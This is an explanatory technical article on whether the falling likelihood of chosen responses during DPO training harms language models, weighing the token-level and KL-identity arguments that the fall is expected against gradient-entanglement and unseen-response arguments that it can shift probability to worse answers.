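# Does a Falling Likelihood of Chosen Responses Harm Models Trained with DPO?

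## What DPO trains and what it means for the chosen response to become less likely

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model to give answers closer to what people want. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate reward model to score answers and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO replaces both steps with ordinary gradient descent on a single loss function, using a dataset of comparisons between answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

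Training with DPO often makes the better answer in each comparison less likely, along with the worse one. Researchers disagree about whether this matters. *From r to Q* (2024), which recasts DPO as learning a reward for every token, has a section headed "Likelihoods should decrease when using DPO". *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls the decrease a "critical issue". Lambert's textbook (September 2026 edition) says that the exact impact "is not well known".

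### Preference pairs, the reference model and the loss

DPO trains on preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ (w for "winner") and a rejected response $y_l$. A human or another language model has judged the chosen response to be the better of the two. The two responses can be very similar. UltraFeedback is a popular dataset of answers by various language models, with GPT-4 as the judge. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found an UltraFeedback pair in which "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" beat "Dan got coke out of the cooler".

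A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Such products are minute, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. Natural logarithms give log-probabilities in nats, and a drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.72.

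Before DPO, developers usually put the model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate given responses. They then freeze one copy as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and continue training another, the policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that generated the pairs as the reference. If no such model is available, they create the reference by fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses, which raises the probability of those responses before DPO begins.

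The loss comes out of the objective that RLHF also uses. That objective asks for a policy with a high average reward $r(x,y)$, minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between policy and reference model. The KL divergence is a non-negative measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, zero only when they are equal, and $\beta > 0$ sets the price of moving away. The best policy under this objective has a known form:

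$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one and is the same for every response to a given prompt. Solving for the reward shows that it is the sum of two terms. One is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under $\pi^*$ and its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the other is $\beta \log Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues combine this with the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, on which a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only a difference of rewards appears there, so the unknown $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the policy in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the probability of the recorded judgements yields the DPO loss:

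$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the dataset, and $\hat r$ is the implicit reward of a response, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$. The implicit reward starts at zero for every response and becomes positive if the response gets more likely than it was under the reference model, or negative if it gets less likely. The margin $m$ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss on a pair is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. The loss starts at about 0.693 and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows.

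### Opposite changes, equal loss

No term in the loss depends on the chosen response alone. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and two policies that have moved away from the same reference model in different ways:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability, chosen response (nats) | +10 | −10 |
| Change in log-probability, rejected response (nats) | −10 | −30 |
| Implicit reward, chosen response | +1 | −1 |
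| Implicit reward, rejected response | −1 | −3 |
| Margin | 2 | 2 |
| Loss | 0.127 | 0.127 |

The chosen response is about 22,000 times more likely than it was at the start under policy A and about 22,000 times less likely under policy B, yet DPO gives both policies exactly the same loss. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) states more generally that the loss does not directly constrain the absolute likelihood of either response or how probability is spread over all other responses. Since the probabilities of all responses must sum to one, policy B has made something outside the pair more likely, but the loss does not show what.

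This sits awkwardly with the usual description of a DPO training step. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\big]$$

and Rafailov and colleagues explain that it increases the likelihood of the chosen response and decreases that of the rejected one. That is true of each term taken by itself. But both terms act on the same parameters. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step on a single pair changes the log-probability of the chosen response in proportion to $\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$, which is negative when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response has the larger one. The margin, meanwhile, changes in proportion to $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$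 and so still grows. For two near-identical sentences about Dan and his coke, a large overlap between the gradients is just what one would expect. The documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a widely used implementation, now tells users that DPO typically works by suppressing the rejected response and not by raising the chosen one.

### How big is a fall?

The same fall in likelihood looks much larger when measured over a whole response than per token. Suppose a 200-token chosen response loses 10 nats of log-likelihood. The whole response becomes about 22,000 times less likely, but if the loss is spread evenly, each token loses 0.05 nats and keeps about 95% of its probability. If the model would have written a word 60% of the time at some point in the response, it now writes it 57% of the time, which would be hard to notice in generated text.

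The drop in log-probability might also come from a single token. If 199 tokens keep their probabilities and the remaining one falls from 99% to 0.0045%, the sum and the per-token average are the same as in the previous case, but the model has effectively stopped writing that word in that place.

A one-token response can become much less likely without the meaning of the model's answer changing. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on single prompts, with "Yes" as the chosen response and "No" as the rejected one. At its largest drop, averaged over ten runs, the probability of "Yes" went from 0.99 to 0.03. This fall in log-probability of about 3.5 nats was roughly a third of the fall in the 200-token example, yet it almost completely displaced the original answer. But the tokens that gained probability were "yes" in lower case and versions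 of the word with a leading space.

Long training produces much larger changes. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Medium, a small model by current standards, on 100 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of judgements about helpful and harmless replies. On those same pairs, the average log-probability, summed over tokens, fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for chosen responses and from −258.9 to −436.9 for rejected responses between the first pass through the data and the thousandth. The gap widened from 11.7 to 128.6, so judged by the loss, training was going well throughout. A thousand passes is extreme, and Sasaki and Sato gave their larger models only three, so the size of this fall should not be taken as typical.

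A log-probability of −247 corresponds to a probability of around $10^{-107}$. In practice, the model would never generate that exact response, before or after training, so the probability it loses is negligible in itself. A fall in the likelihood of a long response matters only if it indicates something about the responses the model does generate.

### Quantities with similar names

Authors who report the fall measure it in several ways, and a result for one measure does not automatically hold for another.

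The DPO loss uses log-probabilities summed over tokens. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, train on these sums but report the average per token. Averaged over a dataset, the two measures can move in opposite directions, because the sum gives long responses more weight. For example, if a 400-token response loses 20 nats and a 10-token response gains 5, the average sum falls by 7.5 nats while the average per-token figure rises by 0.225. Metric labels don't reliably show which measure is reported. Hugging Face describes its logged metric `logps/chosen` as the average log-probability of "the tokens in the chosen completion", which reads like a per-token figure, but Sasaki and Sato use the same label for whole-response sums averaged over pairs.

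Other papers plot the implicit reward, as *From r to Q* does for a model trained to summarise Reddit posts. For a fixed set of pairs and a fixed reference model, this curve has the same shape as the curve of summed log-probabilities, shifted to start at zero and scaled by $\beta$. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, reports a chosen reward that rises briefly under DPO and then declines steadily. During such a decline, the chosen response is becoming less likely, but it is less likely than it was before DPO only once the curve falls below zero.

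Studies also differ in which pairs they use. Sasaki and Sato measured the fall on training pairs, while Shi and colleagues measured likelihood on validation pairs. Yang and colleagues compared a Llama 3 model before and after DPO on a held-out test set, and found that the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell there too. They take this as a sign that DPO may harm the model's ability to generalise. The result does at least show that the fall is not only the model unlearning training responses it had memorised during SFT. But the likelihood of fixed text cannot show whether the model's answers get worse.

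### Likelihood displacement and the disputed question

Razin and colleagues gave the phenomenon the name that most later authors use, likelihood displacement, and a definition. Let $\theta_{\text{init}}$ and $\theta_{\text{fin}}$ be the parameters before and after training on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and suppose that training has reduced the preference loss. Likelihood displacement has occurred if

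$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \ln \pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y_w \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \ln \pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y_w \mid x)$$

In words, the average log-probability of the chosen training responses, summed over tokens and without reference to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is lower at the end of training than at the beginning. They also apply the term to a single pair whose chosen response has become less likely. Usage elsewhere is looser. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses "probability displacement" to mean a tendency for the probabilities of both responses to go to zero, which is a much stronger claim than a drop in the average log-probability of chosen responses.

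Razin and colleagues deliberately define likelihood displacement without reference to response quality, and write that it "is not necessarily problematic". They call it benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when those responses are substantially worse, as when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes it answer "Yes". On this account, the harm depends on which responses gain probability, so the same fall in chosen likelihood can be harmful in one run and harmless in another.

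The dispute is over two separate claims, that the fall predicts worse generated answers and that it causes them. The fall predicts worse answers if, across many trained models or many checkpoints of one model, those with a lower chosen likelihood tend to answer worse. It causes them if preventing the fall and changing nothing else would produce a better model. Too high a learning rate could lower the chosen likelihood and damage the answers by separate routes, in which case the fall would be a useful warning sign but preventing it would not improve the answers. The fall can also cause harm without predicting it. A longer run may improve the answers by widening the margin and harm them through displacement, and if the two effects cancel, a plot of quality against likelihood will look flat even though displacement did damage.

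Shi and colleagues provide evidence on whether the chosen likelihood is a good guide to answer quality. They trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO with six settings of $\beta$, and compared the chosen likelihood with answer quality during training. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of likelihood itself, because changing $\beta$ or the number of steps also changes the margin and much else.

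Experiments that change the loss to keep the chosen likelihood high come closer to testing whether its fall causes harm. The most common change adds a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ times some weight, which directly rewards a high likelihood of the chosen response. Yang and colleagues instead multiply the implicit reward of the rejected response by a factor below one. Neither change isolates the effect of the chosen likelihood. An NLL term adds imitation training, which might help on its own, and Yang and colleagues find that their method gives a higher chosen likelihood but a smaller margin.

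Researchers also need a way to measure whether answers get worse. For open-ended chat, they usually use the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a competitor's. Shi and colleagues use a similar measure, a win probability computed from a reward model's scores on 433 prompts. For mathematics and other tasks with a checkable result, researchers count exact matches with the correct answer, which depends less on a judge's taste. They also track answer length, partly because it distorts the win rate. GPT-4 and similar judges are known to favour long answers, as Lambert notes, so a model can win more comparisons by writing more.

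## The argument that the fall is expected and harmless

*From r to Q*, by Rafailov, Hejna, Park and Finn, makes the main theoretical case for expecting the fall. It rejects the usual reading of the DPO gradient, calling it a "surface level interpretation", though *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still gives that reading.

The argument begins by recasting DPO as learning a reward for every token. It then uses an identity about KL divergence to show that the average implicit reward must fall once the policy differs from the reference model. Both steps hold whether or not the model's answers improve. The fall is harmless only if the lost probability goes to good responses, which the mathematics doesn't establish.

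### Writing as a series of decisions

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as a single choice that earns a single reward. *From r to Q* instead treats each token as a choice and derives DPO in a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token $y_t$. The next state $s_{t+1}$ is always $s_t$ with $y_t$ appended. Each token can earn a reward $r(s_t, y_t)$, and $\beta$ has the same role as before.

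The best token to write depends on what can follow it. The soft Q-function $Q^*$ captures this by adding the token's own reward, a term for the reference model's probability, and the value $V^*$ of the state that the token leads to:

$$Q^*(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

The value of a state is a smoothed maximum of $Q^*$ over all tokens $a$ in the vocabulary, and it is zero once the response has ended:

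$$V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{Q^*(s_t, a)/\beta}$$

The smoothing is what makes the Q-function "soft". With an ordinary maximum, the best policy would always write the single best token. Here it spreads its probability, giving more to tokens with a higher $Q^*$:

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) = e^{(Q^*(s_t, y_t) - V^*(s_t))/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and substituting the first equation gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

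The left-hand side is the implicit reward of one token, and the right-hand side is the token's reward plus the change it makes to the prospects for the rest of the response. A token that spoils a promising response therefore has a negative implicit reward.

To see whether a trained model behaves this way, Rafailov, Hejna, Park and Finn took a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the "entry level position" to a "management position". Their DPO model's per-token rewards stood out at the erroneous words and were similar for the other tokens, although the training data contained only judgements of whole summaries. They present this as a qualitative check and give only a few such examples.

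Adding up the token rewards over a whole response makes all the intermediate values cancel:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t r(s_t, y_t) - V^*(x)$$

The remaining value $V^*(x)$ equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the original derivation, and it cancels between the two responses in a pair for the same reason. Under the optimal policy, a response is less likely than it was under the reference model exactly when its total reward is below $V^*(x)$.

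The threshold $V^*(x)$ is at least the average reward of the reference model's answers, and a few possible answers with very high rewards can raise it far above that average. So a fall in a chosen response's likelihood isn't necessarily damage, because the response can be better than both the rejected one and the reference model's typical answer and still lose probability under the best possible policy.

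*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds a related condition for a single training step. DPO raises the likelihood of a response if its true probability of winning a comparison exceeds the probability implied by the current model. A response that beat a poor competitor in its one recorded comparison could still lose most others.

### The KL identity

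The second part of the argument concerns the average implicit reward over responses that the reference model itself would write. Weighting each response by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = -\beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

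The first step inverts the fraction, which changes the sign of its logarithm, and the second applies the definition of KL divergence. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the average starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes.

For example, if the reference model gives two answers 50% each and the policy gives them 75% and 25%, the log-ratios are +0.41 and −0.69, which average −0.14. The average is negative because any probability one answer gains is lost by the other, and the loss changes the logarithm more than the gain does.

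*From r to Q* states the identity for the choice of a single token, but it holds for any two probability distributions, including distributions over whole responses. It therefore doesn't depend on the token-level theory or on DPO.

Averaging over the policy's own responses reverses the sign and gives $+\beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. On average, training has therefore made the trained model's responses more likely and the reference model's responses less likely. The chosen responses are a fixed set of old text, so their likelihood can fall throughout a run while the model's new answers improve.

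### The extra premise about chosen responses

The identity applies to samples from the reference model, but chosen responses come from a dataset. *From r to Q* acknowledges this gap and closes it by appealing to the common practice of creating the reference model by SFT on the chosen responses. If SFT succeeds completely, the reference model's samples follow the same distribution as the chosen responses, so the average implicit reward of the chosen responses must also equal $-\beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. A follow-up by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, writes this step with an approximation sign, which is more accurate because SFT never matches a dataset perfectly.

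A little algebra shows how much rides on the approximation. Let $p_w$ be the distribution from which the chosen responses come. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \text{KL}(p_w \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \text{KL}(p_w \,\|\, \pi)$$

The chosen likelihood falls on average if the policy ends up further from the chosen responses than the reference model was, and rises if the policy ends up closer. SFT on the chosen responses shrinks the reference model's distance from them. After thorough SFT that distance is close to zero, so the chosen likelihood is about as high as it can get and almost any further change lowers it. If developers fine-tuned the model on something else, the distance may be large, which leaves the chosen likelihood plenty of room to rise.

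Many developers now build their pairs in another way, by sampling both responses from the reference model and letting a judge pick the better one. In that case the identity constrains the two responses together. Their implicit rewards average $-\beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, so if the average margin is $M$, the chosen responses have an average implicit reward of

$$\frac{M}{2} - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

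This is positive as long as half the margin exceeds the KL term. For a small change in the policy, the margin grows in proportion to the change, while the KL divergence grows with the square of the change. So if the margin rises at the start of training, the chosen likelihood on fresh pairs of this kind should rise too. A fall from the first steps would need some other explanation.

The identity also does not determine the size of the fall, even after ordinary SFT. Suppose the reference model answers "Yes" with probability 0.99 and "No" with probability 0.01, and "Yes" is the chosen response. A policy that cuts "No" to 0.0001 and gives the rest to "Yes" widens the gap between the two log-probabilities by 4.6 nats. The average log-ratio over the reference model's samples falls to −0.036, as the identity requires, yet "Yes" becomes slightly more likely. Taking probability away from text that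 the reference model hardly ever writes increases $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ only slightly. So the identity did not force the near-total loss of "Yes" that Razin and colleagues found in their Llama-3-8B runs.

### Runs with and without SFT

Rafailov, Hejna, Park and Finn tested the role of SFT by training Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model, on the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, using the default settings of the original DPO code. With SFT before DPO, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries fell while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the implicit reward of chosen summaries stayed above zero. Contrastive preference learning, a related method for sequential decision problems, behaved similarly on a bin-picking task, where implicit rewards rose if training skipped SFT.

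This is what the premise predicts, since DPO can still make the chosen summaries more likely when the reference model has not yet learned to imitate them. But the language-model comparison covers one model and one dataset, and skipping SFT changes the starting model in many ways besides its distance from the chosen responses. The plots also show only rewards, not whether the run with the falling likelihood produced better or worse summaries.

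Razin and colleagues dispute that SFT is the underlying cause. They repeated their single-prompt experiments on base models, which had not gone through SFT, and the probability of the chosen token still dropped. They found the same with IPO, a related loss that aims for a fixed margin. Their results show that the fall can happen without the premise that *From r to Q* uses to derive it, though they don't contradict the identity, which is a theorem. SFT on the chosen responses is one sufficient reason to expect a fall, and the overlap between the gradients of the two responses can be another.

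Later accounts often omit the premise. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, summarises the KL argument as showing that DPO "inevitably lowers the likelihood of the chosen response", without mentioning SFT on those responses. Lan considers the fall harmful, so people who aren't trying to defend DPO also overstate the argument.

Lan's own figures count against the claim that the fall is inevitable, at least for preference training in general. For an arithmetic problem about a printer, where both answers were correct, Lan reports that DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen answer from −14.3 to −121.5 and of the rejected answer from −43.4 to −443.2. Lan's modified loss, MaPPO, multiplies the implicit reward of the rejected response by a factor between zero and one, which depends on how much better a reward model rates the chosen response.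 With this loss, the rejected answer still fell to −321.1, but the chosen answer rose to −10.4. In Lan's main experiments, the chosen response is the best of eight samples from the model and the rejected response is the worst. The KL identity limits only the average over all samples, so the best of eight can gain probability while the other seven lose it.

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, likewise describes the Q-function framework as predicting a lower chosen likelihood under DPO, without stating the condition. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B with a version of DPO that uses per-token averages and adds an NLL term. Measured with unquantized base weights, the log-probability of chosen training responses fell by 0.173 nats per token partway through training and ended 0.028 below its starting value. Yuan interprets the dip as a decline in the predicted direction that the NLL term mostly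 held back. But suppression of the rejected responses accounted for at least 96% of the margin at every checkpoint, so a policy can greatly lower the likelihood of rejected responses while barely changing that of chosen ones.

The identity also doesn't imply that the fall continues at every step. It compares two fixed distributions, and a policy that moves back towards the reference model regains the lost likelihood. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* tracks individual chosen responses over four epochs (passes through the training data). Under DPO, 99.63% of those that became less likely in the first epoch continued to fall in each of the next three. The figure was 4.21% under SquaredPO, a loss that pushes a chosen response's likelihood back up more strongly the further it has fallen. The identity applies equally to both losses, so it can't explain the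 difference.

### From expected to harmless

If the premise holds, the chosen likelihood has to fall, but it would also fall for a policy that had learned to write nonsense. That policy's distribution would also differ from the reference model's, so its average implicit reward on the reference model's samples would also be negative. The identity measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, but not whether the change was good.

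*From r to Q* itself warns that, after SFT on the chosen responses, DPO lowers the likelihood of all the data in favour of "extrapolated responses", and that this could cause over-fitting. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) argues more specifically that the freed probability may go to other outputs that nobody prefers.

An example with invented numbers shows both possibilities. Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: A is chosen, B is rejected, and C never appears in the data. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. If C is an excellent answer with a reward of 3, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the three probabilities by $e^1$, $e^0$ and $e^3$ and divides the results by their sum, 3.94, which gives policy 1 in the table. If C is a terrible answer with a reward of −3, the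 same calculation gives policy 2.

| | Reference model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (chosen) | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Probability of B (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Probability of C (unseen) | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.003 |
| Margin between A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO loss on the pair | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Mean reward if C is worth 3 | 0.90 | 1.94 | 0.85 |
| Mean reward if C is worth −3 | 0.30 | −1.12 | 0.83 |

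When C is excellent, policy 1 does what defenders of the fall have in mind. The probability of the chosen response, A, drops from 0.60 to 0.41, and the mean reward more than doubles. A's reward of 1 is above the reference model's mean of 0.9 but below $V^*(x) = \log 3.94 = 1.37$, so its probability has to fall. Policy 2 keeps A likely, which is a mistake here, and ends up slightly worse than the reference model.

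But if C is terrible, policy 1 has the same probabilities, margin and loss, while its mean reward drops from 0.30 to −1.12. Judgements between A and B can't distinguish the two cases, however many are collected. If judges prefer A in 73% of comparisons, as the Bradley–Terry model implies for a reward difference of 1, both policies fit their verdicts perfectly. Only a comparison that includes C, or a built-in tendency of the network to favour good unseen answers over bad ones, could settle which policy training should reach.

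The average log-ratio over the reference model's samples is negative for both policies (−0.47 for policy 1 and −0.36 for policy 2), but A becomes less likely under policy 1 and more likely under policy 2. The reference model in this example was not trained with SFT on A alone, so the identity does not determine whether A becomes more or less likely.

The theory behind DPO doesn't rule out the bad outcome, even though it derives the policy as the optimum for a reward. *From r to Q* notes that any language model is optimal for some reward function at the token level. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) derives the corresponding result for whole responses. If any policy's implicit reward is put into the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty, the best achievable policy is the one that produced that reward. The implicit reward changes as training changes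 the policy, so the result doesn't mean that DPO is maximising a fixed outside standard of quality. For example, Policy 1 is optimal for a reward function that assigns C a reward of 3, even in the case where C deserves −3.

Real training also differs from the example because it may not stop at the optimum. A typical dataset records one verdict for each pair, so the loss on that pair keeps shrinking as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum at the correct reward difference. *From r to Q* explains why the average implicit reward is lower at the optimum than at the start, but this doesn't show that the fall is harmless for a policy that has gone past the optimum.

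In their follow-up, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes on the TL;DR data with DPO and two related losses, using seven settings of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. The win rate first rose and then declined as the implicit reward of held-out chosen summaries fell further. They conclude that decreasing likelihoods aren't necessarily a problem and are "even necessary for improvement".

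The first half of that conclusion fits their data, but "necessary" goes too far. As they point out, after SFT on the chosen summaries, the size of the fall roughly measures the policy's distance from the reference model. A policy with no fall is therefore close to one that DPO hasn't changed, so its failure to beat the reference model is unsurprising. To show that the fall itself is necessary, they would have needed policies that had moved equally far while keeping the chosen likelihood high. The win rate also declines at larger distances, so even in the experiments of the argument's own proponents, the fall accompanies better summaries only up to a point.

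## The argument that the fall can carry a model towards worse answers

The DPO loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two responses in a pair, so the data and the network's shared parameters determine how likely each one becomes. If both lose probability, the loss doesn't control which other responses gain it. That makes harm possible, but a trained network might still tend to move probability towards good answers. Critics therefore need to explain where the probability goes in a real network and find cases where it went to bad answers.

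### Gradient entanglement

Because DPO changes both responses through the same parameters, pushing one down can drag the other with it. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. A small training step on one pair, as noted earlier, changes the chosen log-probability by about $C\,(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l)$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities and $C$ is positive. The matching change for the rejected response is

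$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The inner product $g_w \cdot g_l$ appears in both expressions. Its size decides which of three things happens:

| Inner product $g_w \cdot g_l$ | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared lengths | rises | falls |
| Between them, with the rejected gradient longer | falls | falls further |
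| Between them, with the chosen gradient longer | rises further | rises |

Suppose the squared lengths are 4 for the chosen gradient and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 5. In units of $C$, the chosen log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected one falls by 4, so the margin grows by 3. If the two lengths are swapped, the chosen log-probability rises by 4 and the rejected one rises by 1. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was longer, which would explain why researchers report falls more often than rises.

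Yuan and colleagues' own runs suggest that the fall isn't universal. They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B with DPO on the TL;DR summaries and tracked the whole-response log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses on evaluation pairs. Both trended upwards for Mistral 7B, especially late in training, and downwards for Llama-3 8B. The Mistral result is uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper they say that likelihoods tend to fall under DPO on the same model and dataset. The Llama result counts against attributing the fall to SFT on the chosen responses, since they did no such SFT before these runs.

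A rise in the likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected responses can also be harmful. If the rejected response is unsafe, training has made unsafe text more likely even though the loss fell. A high likelihood for the chosen response therefore doesn't prove that training went well.

Similar responses are the most prone to entanglement. Yuan and colleagues analyse a pair that differs in a single word in the middle. The two responses are identical up to that word, so their gradients cancel there and the probabilities of those earlier words don't change. A training step then raises the probability of the chosen word. After that word, both responses continue with the same words in slightly different contexts. The step lowers the probability of these remaining words in the chosen response, assuming the shared ending is at least as likely after the chosen word as after the rejected one. A longer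 shared ending makes the total fall larger.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, which had to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen likelihood rose. It fell when both responses also contained the word "sentiment", and fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients became more similar in the same order, as the theory predicted. But in the two longer cases the measured gradients did not meet the theory's condition for a fall, even though the likelihood fell. They attribute this to the approximation being too loose.

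This example also shows that entanglement need not be harmful. According to their analysis, the word that gives the verdict becomes more likely, while the stock phrase after it becomes less likely. A developer who saw only the summed log-probability would worry, even though the model had got better at the task.

The worry is stronger when the chosen response is close to ideal. Yuan and colleagues give the examples of a stronger model's responses, which a smaller model should learn to copy, and human solutions to mathematics and coding problems. A developer wants such responses to become more likely, or at least no less likely. Yuan and colleagues concede that the ideal behaviour is unclear when both responses are samples from a model still in training.

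### Responses that never appear in the data

Defenders of the fall hope that the lost probability goes to responses better than any in the data. Two 2025 papers with two authors in common give a mathematical reason for doubt. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* shows that a response's probability rises only if the response wins more often than the model implies, and doesn't change if the response appears in no comparison. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) make the same point about excellent responses. If the dataset contains none, DPO has no signal that would make them more likely, however low the loss gets.

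The reasoning is easiest to follow for a policy that works like a giant lookup table, with a separate adjustable score $s(y)$ for every response and probabilities proportional to $e^{s(y)}$. The normalising factor cancels in the margin:

$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = s(y_w) - s(y_l)$$

A training step on the pair therefore changes only two scores. The probabilities of the remaining responses can still rise or fall a little, because all probabilities must sum to one, but they all change by the same factor. If the reference model gives 1% to a very good unseen answer and 3% to a very bad one, the bad answer stays three times as likely throughout training.

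A companion lemma in the *Sampling Quality* paper is worse for DPO. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, one can shrink the probabilities of all responses in the data to a millionth of what they were and distribute the remaining probability among responses outside the data in any way. Every margin stays the same, so the new policy also minimises the loss. The three-response example in the previous section is a small instance of this.

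Pan and colleagues also work out what DPO's optimum looks like without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions from which the dataset draws its chosen and rejected responses, independently of each other, the optimum is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With $\beta = 1$ and rejected responses sampled from the reference model, this is $\pi_w$, so the trained model's responses would have the same distribution as the chosen ones. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is unreasonable to expect answers much better than the chosen ones. This fits their experiments, in which better chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference.

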